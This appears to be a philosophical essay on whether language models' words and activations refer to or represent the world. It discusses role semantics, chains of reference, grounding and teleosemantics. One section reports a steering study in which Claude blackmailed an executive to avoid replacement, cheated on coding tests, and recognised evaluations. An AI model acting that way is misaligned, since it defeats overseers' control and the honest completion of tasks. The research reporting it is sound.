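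A goal is about something that hasn't happened yet, so its fulfilment can't have caused it, and a goal isn't mistaken just because it is unfulfilled. A goal's role is to produce steps towards an outcome and to stop producing them once the outcome is reached. Block's article distinguishes explaining why a state is a desire instead of a belief from explaining what it is a desire for, and a role might explain the first without the second. Suppose a state keeps a coding model working until its program passes some tests. The goal might be a program that works or just one that passes. Researchers could distinguish these by supplying faulty tests and seeing when the model stops.

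### The emotion directions in Claude

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study of internal states that we learn more about from their effects on behaviour than from what activates them. The researchers took 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character feels each one. The model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, or 205,200 in all, and was told not to use the emotion word or its synonyms. To find each emotion's direction, the researchers averaged the activations for that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions, much as Marks and Tegmark did for truth. They then removed the main patterns of variation that also appeared in emotionally neutral text.

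These directions detect emotional content, but much of that detection could depend on vocabulary. Barenholtz tried a similar test on 12 emotions, using stories another model wrote under the same ban. Averages of fixed word vectors picked the right emotion for 41–51% of the stories, compared with 8.3% for uniform guessing. Vocabulary does not easily explain another of Sofroniew and colleagues' results. They wrote a message from a user who feels great after taking the painkiller Tylenol. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 mg, with no other change, increased the activation of the "terrified" direction in the model's later layers.

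To test what the directions do, the researchers next asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and turned its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 directions, the size of the effect correlated with how well each direction's ordinary activation had predicted the model's preferences ($r=0.85$).

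Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model in two tests of misbehaviour. In one, an AI assistant learns from company emails that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In the other, the model has to write a function that sums a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible, and can cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test cases. The table shows how often the model used blackmail or cheated when the researchers added or subtracted a direction at 5% of the typical size of an activation.

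| | Blackmail | Cheating on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when strongly steered away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered equally strongly towards it. On the list-adding task, a transcript steered towards "desperate" showed no sign of emotion, so steering doesn't work only by making the model write desperate-sounding text.

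The blackmail test used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version too often recognised that it was in a test. Steering also shows what a direction can do when researchers strengthen it, which may differ from what it normally does. Some evidence about its normal role comes from six versions of the blackmail scenario run without steering, where the "desperate" direction tended to be more active in the versions that led to more blackmail.

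The "desperate" direction affects how often the model cheats on a programming task. If we knew only that the direction responds to stories about desperate people, we might expect it to affect how the model writes such stories, but hardly whether it cheats. Still, a single effect isn't enough to identify a direction's content. Steering towards "calm" has the same results in the table as steering away from "desperate", and steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduces blackmail. To tell these directions apart, we need to know more about their roles, such as which words each makes more probable. For example, "calm" raises the probability of "relax", while "desperate" raises that of "urgent" and "bankrupt".

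In people, knowing that someone else is desperate has a different role from being desperate. The desperation direction in Claude has some of each role, because it comes from stories about other characters but also changes what the assistant does. It tracks the emotion relevant to the current text, including the user's, so it isn't a lasting record of the assistant's mood. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) interprets the study as evidence of emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues call the pattern "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels anything.

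They also applied the same directions to the model before post-training. The two versions had similar activations just before a reply, correlating at 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. Post-training made "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" less active. This comparison assumes that each direction kept its meaning through post-training. On a functional-role account, similar activations don't establish that, because a direction's effects could change while its causes stayed the same.

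### Twin Earth and two-factor theories

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment suggests that a thought's internal role can't determine what it refers to. Twin Earth is exactly like our planet, except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a different chemical that looks and tastes the same as H₂O. People there also call it "water". Your thought that water is greenish is about H₂O, while your twin's thought on Twin Earth is about XYZ, even though both thoughts have the same internal role.

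If people on Twin Earth wrote the same texts as we do, they could train a language model with the same weights as one of ours. The "water" directions in the two models would respond in the same way to every prompt and intervention, so no experiment on the models could show that one direction was about H₂O and the other about XYZ.

Harman replies that a concept's role has always included its relations to things in the world, past and present, so the twins' concepts have different roles. Block calls these "long-arm" roles. Other philosophers prefer a two-factor theory, which keeps an internal role and adds an external factor that fixes reference, perhaps through causes or selection. "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" share the external factor because they are about the same person, but they differ in internal role, which explains why Lois Lane might believe only the first. A two-factor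 theory also suits the word "I", which everyone uses by the same rule to refer to different people.

Fodor and Lepore ask what connects the two factors. If they are independent, a sentence could have the internal role of "water is greenish" but be true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Block replies that anyone who accepts that sentences have both inferential roles and truth conditions faces the same question. This is a fair defence of the theory, but interpretability researchers would still need to know which external factor goes with a given role. Newman's objection shows that they can't work this out from the role alone, because the same pattern of relations fits many sets of things.

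A few outside links might settle the rest. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Patel and Pavlick in which language models could match the rest of their structure to a real domain after being given a few examples that connected words with it. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, which matters for "water" but not for "justice". For a text-only model, the links could also come through the community whose words it uses. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that relations among words can carry traces of how people refer to things but don't create reference by themselves.

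### Whether two models can share a concept

If every inference contributes to a concept's meaning, a small difference in any of them could change that meaning. Suppose one model has learned that Laika was a dog that went into space and another has not. Their "dog" states have slightly different roles, so on this view they have different contents. Even one more step of training could change what all of a model's states mean. Fodor and Lepore argue that a theory with this consequence is useless for psychology, because psychology depends on different people sharing beliefs. Such a theory would be just as bad for interpretability, since no finding about "dog" in one model would apply to another.

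One response is to count only some inferences as essential, such as the one from "dog" to "animal" but not the one about Laika. Traditionally, the essential inferences are those that are valid because of meaning alone, but W. V. Quine doubted that we can separate these from inferences that rest on facts about the world. Block mentions an alternative from Paul Horwich, that the essential rules are those that explain people's other uses of a word. This answer is more promising for neural networks, because researchers can test whether removing one link disrupts many others. If cutting the link from "dog" to "animal" also disrupted the model's answers about feeding, breathing and ageing, that link would explain far more of the state's use than the one about Laika.

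Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, instead accepts that an expression's meaning is its role in the complete system of expressions. Someone who takes this view can still say that two models have similar concepts, even if they share none exactly. For models $A$ and $B$, researchers could calculate how similar the directions $\mathbf{v}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ for each pair of concepts are within each model:

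$$S^A_{ij}=\cos(\mathbf{v}^A_i,\mathbf{v}^A_j)\qquad\qquad S^B_{ij}=\cos(\mathbf{v}^B_i,\mathbf{v}^B_j)$$

Researchers could then measure how well the two models' tables of cosine similarities correlate, even if the models' activations have different numbers of dimensions. But cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't capture the direction of an inference, such as the fact that being a dog implies being an animal but not the reverse. A high correlation therefore shows that two models group concepts in similar ways, but researchers would need interventions to show that the models also draw similar inferences.

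A related objection is that the role of a phrase seems not to depend only on the roles of its parts. Someone may infer danger from "rattling snake" but not from "rattling" or "snake" alone. Block answers that either this inference isn't essential to the phrase's meaning, or the roles of the two words include what happens when they occur together. The second answer fits language models well, because a state's effects in them usually depend on the other words in the text.

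### When a role includes mistakes

A state's actual role includes its errors. If the "dog" state also responds to descriptions of coyotes, those responses are part of its role, and so are the false conclusions that follow. Block describes an example from Saul Kripke about arithmetic. Someone who says that 57 + 65 = 5 may mean addition and be mistaken. Or they may be correct because they mean a different operation, which gives 5 here and matches addition in every other case.

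One reply is that people who mean addition would correct themselves, but someone who means the other operation might be disposed to make the same "corrections". Another is to describe an ideal role that leaves out interference, as the law of falling bodies leaves out friction. This is sometimes possible in a neural network. If one part of a model computes 122 and another part overrides it, there is a good case that the model means addition and something interferes. If a single mechanism produces the 5 along with all the right answers, there is much less reason to treat the 5 as a mistake.

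Hacohen's answer distinguishes a type of component from its individual instances. Nerve fibres from the inner ear have the function of tracking head speed because this ability helps explain how gaze stays steady. If one person's fibres fail to track it, they malfunction. Similarly, the state's ability to track dogs might help explain how a model correctly answers questions about dogs, in which case its responses to coyotes are malfunctions. But if researchers want to explain all the model's answers, including the wrong ones, "dog or coyote" may explain more. How to resolve the disjunction problem therefore depends on what researchers choose to explain.

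Justin Garson objects that this reduces malfunction to a part's failing to do what we want. He would like retractable metal claws, but his hands aren't defective because they lack them. Hacohen replies that no adequate explanation of any human ability cites such claws, so preferences alone can't create a function. But he accepts that researchers' aims help determine which ability they explain. Neander thinks this makes the account circular, because aims are also about things. Hacohen answers that he wants to explain only how neuroscientists use "representation", not how anything comes to be about anything. Interpretability researchers could adopt the definition for the same limited purpose, perhaps choosing the abilities for which people deploy a model. But the definition wouldn't give the state a standard of error independent of anyone's purposes.

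Some philosophers define roles by what a speaker ought to infer rather than what they do infer. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) defends a view of this kind, on which an expression has content because of what it commits a speaker to and what entitles them to say it, within a practice of giving and assessing reasons. The view allows for error, since people can fail to honour their commitments. But because content comes from that practice rather than from the network, no discovery about a model's internal states could show by itself that they represent anything.

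## Reference inherited from human language

People used the names "Paris" and "Peano" to talk about a city and a mathematician long before anyone trained a language model on their texts. On a linguistically grounded account, these names in a model's output may refer to the same city and man, because the model learned the names from those texts. The model would not need a camera or any experience of cities. It is much less clear what this implies about the activations that produce the output.

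### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) gave the best-known argument that text alone is not enough to learn meaning. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

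The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation $M\subseteq E\times I$, where $E$ is the set of expressions in a language and $I$ is the set of communicative intents, the things people use expressions to get across. Their argument then runs as follows:

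1. Meaning relates expressions to communicative intents, which concern things outside language.
2. A system trained only to predict text receives only expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data about one side of it.
4. So a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning.

The third premise is the doubtful one. Bender and Koller support it by imagining a model that trains on all the Java code on GitHub without seeing a program run, and then has to give a program's output. But they concede that real code includes unit tests, which state the output a program should give for a given input. A learner that could interpret those tests would have partial access to what the code means. Ordinary text contains something similar, since people often write down what they saw, what they did about it and what happened next.

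The story's prediction has also held up poorly. When Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models can give sensible advice about bears, and Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe them as able to converse fluently on virtually any topic. Bender and Koller could still answer that giving good advice about bears is different from knowing what "bear" refers to.

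Even if they are right about that, their conclusion concerns what a system can learn. It doesn't follow that the system's words fail to refer, since people often use words that refer to things they know almost nothing about.

### How a name reaches Peano

On an older theory of names, a speaker associates a description $D_N$ with a name $N$, and the name refers to whatever fits the description:

$$\text{ref}(N)=\text{the unique }x\text{ such that }D_N(x)$$

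*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) gives a counterexample, in the style of the philosopher Saul Kripke, to the theory that a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's description. Luke, a student, has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Kurt Gödel proved that, so Luke's only description fits Gödel. Yet when Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. The description "the man whose contemporaries called him Peano" doesn't rescue the theory, because it's possible that neither man was called Peano in his lifetime.

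On Kripke's alternative account, a name refers through a chain of use. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and other people pick it up from them. Someone at the far end of the chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman without being able to tell him from Murray Gell-Mann. The theory is externalist, meaning that reference depends partly on facts the speaker may not know. Mandelkern and Linzen also use history to explain why "water" refers to different liquids on Earth and Twin Earth. Sometimes reference relies on living experts instead. Many English speakers can't distinguish elms from beeches, but "elm" still refers to elms when they say it.

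Mandelkern and Linzen then imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell out Luke's sentence. The trail isn't about Peano, because no chain of use connects the ants with him. A language model that trains on the sentence Luke read and then repeats the mistake resembles Luke in one important respect, because its training text has a history that leads back to Peano. The model may lack experience of Peano and true beliefs about him, but so does Luke. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think the question is whether the model belongs to a community of speakers who use the name, which they don't claim to have settled.

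They add the case of Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably accept that Izzy's words refer. But Izzy is a human who wants to get out, so the example doesn't show whether a system with only the text would belong to the community too.

If a model's words do refer, its sentences can be judged false by a standard that correlation could not provide. For example, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" is false no matter how often the training text repeats it.

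### Whether a model has to intend anything

Kripke required people who pick up a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you start a new chain. Language models can't meet this condition if they have no intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that their outputs have no literal meaning because literal meaning requires certain intentions, which models can't plausibly have.

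The seriousness of the problem depends on which intentions reference requires. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the requirement that speakers intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs, because Luke would then refer to Gödel. A weaker requirement is that speakers intend, perhaps only implicitly, to follow their community's usage. Young children seem to do this without knowing what reference is. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models meet this requirement.

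In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that models have no mental states and argues that the names they use still refer. People mostly use names automatically, so once someone has learned a name, it keeps its reference unless they form an intention to use it differently. But learning the name requires a mechanism that links the learner's future use to other people's past use. In people this mechanism is an intention, but Koch argues that training can serve the same function in a language model, because developers build the model to use words as its training texts do. He extends the argument to what he calls paradigm terms, which include words for kinds of things.

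*Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (Green 2025) calls this strategy needlessly controversial because a model, unlike a person, learns words from their statistical distribution and can't look at a beach ball and call it red. Koch answers in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that he never claimed that models work as people do. He says they only have to continue the same naming practice, which a person who couldn't see the ball could also do.

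Green prefers an idea from J. L. Austin, that someone can utter a sentence with its usual meaning if they produce it with sensitivity to its grammar. You could say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb, and "mbwa" would still refer to dogs. Koch objects that even this requires an intention, since a cough that sounds exactly like "go" is not an utterance of the word. But the cough also fails Green's condition, because it doesn't result from sensitivity to grammar, so the example doesn't show that intentions are needed.

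*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that the names a model produces belong to human chains of communication, but holds that they can still refer derivatively, because of what the designers intended. Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, drops the requirement of an intention altogether. As Millière and Buckner report, Pepp argues from cases of involuntary reference and from children's speech that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on a reference.

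Repetition can't explain how names that a model makes up refer to things. A model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters, give one part of it a new name and keep using it. No chain links that name to the training data. One response is that we should credit models with intentions if doing so best explains their behaviour. Pepp suggests that they may have a more basic ability to have a particular thing in mind. On that suggestion, the new name refers to part of the drawing because an internal state of the model is already about that part. For inherited names such as "Peano", externalists hope to explain reference without settling what any internal state is about.

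### Random strings and copied words

Koch contrasts his own sentence "Kripke was a philosopher" with the same string produced by a random letter generator. The generator's string would not be about Kripke. The generator would have produced the same letters even if Kripke's parents had given him a different surname, whereas Koch would have written a different sentence.

Randomness alone doesn't prevent words from referring. Suppose people write the names of logicians on slips of paper, and someone draws a slip from a hat. The draw is random, but "Peano" on the slip refers to Peano because whoever wrote it was using his name. Language models are harder to classify because their tokens are often only pieces of words. If a model with random weights happened to output "Pe" and then "ano", it would be much like a program that picks letters at random. After training, the model puts the pieces together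 because people wrote Peano's name.

A much simpler program could count how often each word follows each other word in a library and use the counts to write new text. If the writers of the library's books had called Peano something else, the program would too. It has no conflicting intentions, and its programmer built it to continue the writers' usage. By Koch's standard, its "Peano" seems to refer to Peano. Koch could require closer imitation of human language, but Luke's ignorance doesn't stop his names from referring, and it's hard to see why clumsy imitation should stop the program's. I would accept that the program's "Peano" refers to Peano, and therefore that a word can refer to him even if it comes from a table of counts in which nothing represents him.

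### From the word to the activation

Mandelkern and Linzen confine their claims to words, as does Koch, and neither paper argues that a model's activations are about anything. A phone's predictive keyboard illustrates the difference. If the phone stores "Peano" in a memory slot, the name on the screen may refer to Peano, but the slot is most naturally described as storing a word.

To conclude that an activation represents Peano because the model's word "Peano" refers to him, one would need something like these premises:

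1. The name in the model's output refers to Peano.
2. An identifiable internal state controls how the model uses the name.
3. The state distinguishes Peano from anything else that shares his name.
4. The state carries information about Peano, and not only about how people use the word.
5. The model relies on the state because of that information.

The dispute over intentions is about the first premise. Researchers can test the second and third premises name by name, and the third sometimes fails. For example, Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron makes the same contribution whether the text concerns the password-cracking tool or the Gospel writer, so it more plausibly represents the word than either referent.

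The fourth and fifth premises are the most contested. A text-only model gets all its information about Peano from text, and a model trained to predict text might need only facts about the word "Peano". Millière and Buckner likewise require both, and add that the state must have the function of carrying the information.

Anyone who could establish the last two premises would hardly need the first, because on a tracking account the state would then have its content whether or not the output referred. For example, the evidence that Othello-GPT's internal board represents squares doesn't depend on the model having names for them. Human reference still helps explain how information reaches a language model, since texts carry information about Peano partly because their authors were writing about him.

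Gareth Evans's theory of names ties reference more closely to what is inside a speaker. As Koch explains it, a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a speaker associates with it, even if much of that information is false. Evans was writing about beliefs, but the idea could also apply to whatever information a model has stored under "Peano". If most of it came from texts about Peano's life and work, he would be the dominant source. If most of it came from muddled accounts of Gödel's proof, the dominant source would be less clear. Applying the theory to internal states would therefore require researchers to trace where a state's information came from.

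### Referential profiles

A chain of use may keep "Paris" connected with Paris, but it doesn't explain how a model treats the name differently when the topic is Texas. Rhee tries to explain this with structure inside the model and introduces the referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings, social uses and habits of correction that lets an expression pick out a particular thing. The profile of "Golden Gate Bridge", for example, includes a city, an appearance and a history.

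People build such profiles partly from perception and memory. A language model has only the traces they leave in text, which training turns into numerical relations. According to Rhee, the resulting profiles are spread over many weights and activations, may overlap with one another, and are recovered with the help of context. When a prompt mentions Texas, the surrounding words would bring out one profile of "Paris" and suppress another. Rhee cites activation features for particular entities, neurons associated with facts, and emotion directions as indirect evidence, and concludes only that models may have a derivative form of reference.

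This account is useful for the second and third premises because it identifies what researchers should look for between the word and the output. It is less convincing about what makes a profile about one thing rather than another. Luke's profile of "Peano" consists of a description that fits Gödel. If a profile is about whatever fits it best, Luke's is about Gödel, and this is the old theory of names with all its problems. If the chain of use determines the referent, the profile explains how Luke uses the name but not whom it refers to. Rhee accepts the chain, so the second reading is fairer. But then a rich profile inside a model could still be a profile of how people use a word, much as Barenholtz's word vectors recovered a good deal of geography from the words that appear near place names.

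### Texts as the thing represented

Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* compares language models with city maps and physicists' models of pendulums. All three let their users learn about one thing by examining another. Ruyant argues that users of a language model learn about a class of appropriate texts, which the model's makers define when they filter the training data and reward some answers over others. If the input is "Venus is a" and the output is "planet", the output represents the English word "planet" as a suitable continuation, and that word may in turn refer to planets. Ruyant's view is compatible with Koch's, since a model could represent words that refer to the world without itself representing the world.

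The argument depends on what determines the thing a map or model represents. Resemblance can't be enough, because an inaccurate map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon. Nor can the user's intentions, because someone who tries to find their way around Brussels with that map is misusing it. Ruyant concludes that norms of appropriate use decide, and gives three reasons why the norms for language models concern text:

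- Many tokens are fragments, such as the pieces "und", "es" and "ired" of "undesired", and a fragment of a word doesn't stand for a part of the world.
- Models train on texts, and just as a program trained on molecular data represents molecules, one trained on texts represents something linguistic.
- Their makers call them language models, not world models.

None of these reasons settles what an activation is about. The first concerns inputs and outputs, but the activation over a token can be about more than the token, as with the truth direction that Marks and Tegmark found over full stops. The second doesn't rule out using one thing as evidence of another. For example, seismologists can train a program entirely on instrument readings and use it to locate earthquakes. Text may be much worse evidence of the world than seismograph readings are of earthquakes, but that has to be shown. The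 third relies on a name, which is weak evidence of what a machine does.

Ruyant also holds that false statements are not a defect in a language model, because its makers didn't design it to be accurate about the world. But Ruyant's description of the class of appropriate texts includes factual constraints, which fits poorly with this claim. If the makers' norms exclude false answers, a model whose output attributes Gödel's proof to Peano has misrepresented the class.

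Ruyant's question is about whole models and their users. The norms for using a calculator make its display represent sums, but an engineer still has to examine its circuits to find out which one carries the tens.

### Six positions

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate by the kind of semantics each side attributes to models. Inferential semantics concerns relations between pieces of text, similar to the roles in reasoning that Piantadosi and Hill describe. Referential semantics concerns relations between text and the world, and Søgaard divides it by whether it comes from a model's internal structure or from outside causes such as chains of use. Søgaard finds five positions in the literature and adds a sixth. The second position includes Baggio and Murphy, who wrote an internalist reply to Mandelkern and Linzen.

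| Position | Semantics of language models | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Bender and Koller |
| 2 | Inferential only | Piantadosi and Hill; Rapaport; Baggio and Murphy |
| 3 | Inferential, and referential through internal structure | Søgaard, in earlier work |
| 4 | Inferential, and referential through chains of use | Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch |
| 5 | Inferential, and referential only for chatbots trained on human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |
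| 6 | Inferential, and referential through both internal structure and outside causes | Søgaard |

Rhee would fit best in the sixth row, though the reference is derivative. Ruyant has no obvious row, because the claim that models represent texts is compatible with several views about whether the words in those texts refer.

Søgaard thinks the first position reduces to the second, because a model without inferential semantics would have to memorise all its inferences, and models are too small to memorise their training data. Against the second position, Søgaard points out that researchers have matched words across two languages without translated examples, by aligning the arrangements of the two sets of word vectors. Bender and Koller anticipated this kind of result and argued that, if such translation became accurate, it would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.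 Aligning two vocabularies connects words only with other words, so Søgaard calls the referential semantics it supports "weak".

Søgaard objects that, on the fifth position, two identical models could differ in whether their words refer. This would happen if feedback training left one of them unchanged because it was already as good as it could be. The fourth position has a similar consequence for the accidental model in the Swampman comparison, whose words would have no chain of use behind them. The sixth position softens this result, because that model would still have the internal structure.

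Søgaard suggests that internal structure may fix the reference of colour words, while chains of use fix that of proper names. But he counts a system as having semantics if its words have content, if its internal states have content, or if it understands words, and a system can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. Mandelkern and Linzen belong in the fourth row only because of their view of words. Even if a chain of use connects a model's "Peano" with Peano, the activation over the name could represent the man, the word or neither.

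## Whether training on text can select for content about the world

A model's activation over "Peano" might represent the man, and not just the word, because training preserved it for carrying information about him. Coelho Mollo and Millière develop this idea in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, first circulated in April 2023 and published in final form in February 2026. They argue that a text-only model's internal states can be about the world whether or not anyone interprets them that way.

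Their title adapts the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary can look up a word, then the words in its definition, and so on forever, without learning what any of them refers to. A language model computes with vectors instead of dictionary entries, but it might likewise relate them only to one another and not to anything in the world.

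"Grounding" can mean a link between a word and sensory states, other words, another speaker's interpretation, entries in a database or the thing the word refers to. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only the last of these, which they call referential grounding, explains how a word comes to be about something in the world, because each of the others connects one representation with another. For example, linking "football" to an internal image of a football helps only if the image is already about footballs.

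### The argument

Their case comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. An internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.
2. Human texts carry information about the world, so the states of a model that trains on them can carry it too.
3. Training is a kind of selection, and it can give internal states functions.
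4. Some training preserves states because they carry information about the world, and not only because they carry information about text.
5. So some states of text-only models are about the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's sentences are meaningful when such states help produce them. They do not conclude that the model has a mind or understands anything. Cells in the visual cortex, after all, represent edges without understanding them.

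The first premise comes from teleosemantics. There is a good case for the third, since gradient descent strengthens some tendencies in a network and weakens others because of their results. Most of the dispute is about the second and fourth premises.

### Whether text carries information about the world

People write about things they have seen and done, so the patterns in their texts partly reflect patterns in the world. Even word order can reflect the order of events, as it does in Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici".

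Williams doubts that such links are reliable enough, because people constantly use words for things that are absent, past, future or imaginary. The word "coconut" in a text is poor evidence that a coconut was near the writer, but what people write about coconuts, taken together, is good evidence that coconuts grow on palms and float. A model could therefore have information about what coconuts are like without having any about where a particular coconut is. Fiction is a harder problem, since writers agree about as firmly that dragons breathe fire. To separate coconuts from dragons, a model would have to use other differences between texts, such as mentions of coconuts in shipping records.

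Coelho Mollo and Millière defend indirect links to the world by comparing them with human testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts about it are still about uranium because they learned of it from others. A language model would be connected to uranium in a similar way, through text that people have written about it.

In *Vector Grounding?*, a reply to the first version, Harnad (2023) argues that not all grounding can be indirect. Harnad cites a study of dictionaries in which about 1,000 words were enough to define all the rest. But a reader must already have connected those words with things by recognising and handling them. People who are blind from birth can learn about colour from what others tell them because they have connected enough other words with the world through their own senses, whereas a text-only model hasn't connected any.

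This weakens the comparison with uranium, and Coelho Mollo and Millière now call a model's complete dependence on other people's contact with the world a substantial difference from the biological case. But the second premise still holds, because the history of the word "apple" leads back to people who have eaten apples rather than only to other words. Harnad asks what "apple" means to the model, and his answer requires the model to be able to recognise apples. The second premise requires only that the model's states carry information about them.

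### What each loss depends on

The fourth premise depends on what training rewards, so the formulas matter. In pre-training, a model reads a text up to some point and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which it converts into a probability. For a text of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. The loss is low if the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that really came next. For a single prediction, the gradient with respect to the score $z_v$ of a token $v$ is

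$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{pre}}}{\partial z_v}=p_\theta(v)-[v=x_t]$$

where the bracket equals 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token.

Suppose the text so far is "From the Moon, the Great Wall of China is", and the model gives "visible" a probability of 0.6 and "invisible" 0.3. If the writer's next word was "visible", the gradient is −0.4 for "visible" and 0.3 for "invisible", so the training step raises the score of "visible" and lowers that of "invisible". Nobody could see the Wall from the Moon with the naked eye, but that fact isn't in the formula and could change the step only by changing what the writer wrote.

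Post-training often uses people's preferences between answers. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a second network to predict which answers people will prefer and then trains the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation does without the second network. A rater compares two answers to a prompt $x$ and prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The loss for that comparison is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and

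$$m=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for a frozen copy from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to the copy. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right]$$

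Each step therefore raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected answer. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct, so if the question is whether you can see the Great Wall from the Moon, a rater who prefers "Yes" causes exactly the opposite first step from a rater who prefers "No".

Facts reach the weights only through what people write and what raters choose, but this doesn't rule out training that selects for information about facts. Flies, similarly, affect the evolution of frogs only by changing how many offspring each frog leaves. Millière and Buckner warn against a similar inference, which they call the redescription fallacy. It moves from the premise that pre-training minimises prediction errors to the conclusion that the model does nothing but predict tokens. To find out what training selects for, we have to ask why the writers and raters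 produced the data they did.

### The argument from post-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who compare answers only by how much truth and falsehood they contain. Direct preference optimisation then preserves internal states that help the model give accurate answers. Those states help because they carry information about the facts, so carrying that information becomes their function. The model can still make many mistakes, since a state can fail to perform its function. Coelho Mollo and Millière think training for helpfulness has a similar effect, because whether advice about a leaking tap helps depends on what happens to the tap.

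*Are language models rational?* (2024) uses the same reasoning to explain how a model could acquire beliefs. A pre-trained model's states might represent things without truth being their standard of correctness. If later training selects those states because they contribute to truthful answers, truth becomes part of the standard, and the states can become beliefs.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that a procedure as marginal as training on human preferences should determine whether a model has content, when pre-training accounts for most of what models can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate matters. An impressive machine might have no states with content, even though a bacterium can have simple ones. They also accept a consequence like the one Søgaard objected to. If a second model reached the same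 weights by pre-training alone, through an extraordinary coincidence, its states would lack whatever content the first model's states had gained from human preferences.

This reply deals with Grindrod's objection, but it assumes that the judges' preferences select for information about facts. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, denies this. It assumes teleosemantics to examine the theory's requirements, and concludes that the activations of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their judgements of a model's answers.

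Shea's theory helps explain why this challenge is serious. On that theory, the frog's visual state is about flies, not patterns of light, because flies feed the frog. In post-training, raters' choices play the role of food, since they determine which behavior is reinforced. A state that correlates with the facts helps the model get chosen only because raters tend to believe the facts. The same reasoning therefore supports the view that the state is about what raters believe.

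How much this matters depends on the mistakes raters make. Suppose each rater prefers the true answer 90% of the time and raters make mistakes independently of one another. The model can't predict who will make a mistake on which question, so its best policy is to favour the true answer, which matches 90% of the choices. Now suppose that 80% of raters share the misconception about the Great Wall. On that question, favouring the common belief matches 80% of choices and favouring the truth matches 20%. If 95 questions in every 100 are ordinary and 5 involve shared misconceptions like this one, a state that tracks the truth matches 86.5% of choices overall, and one that tracks the majority belief matches 89.5%.

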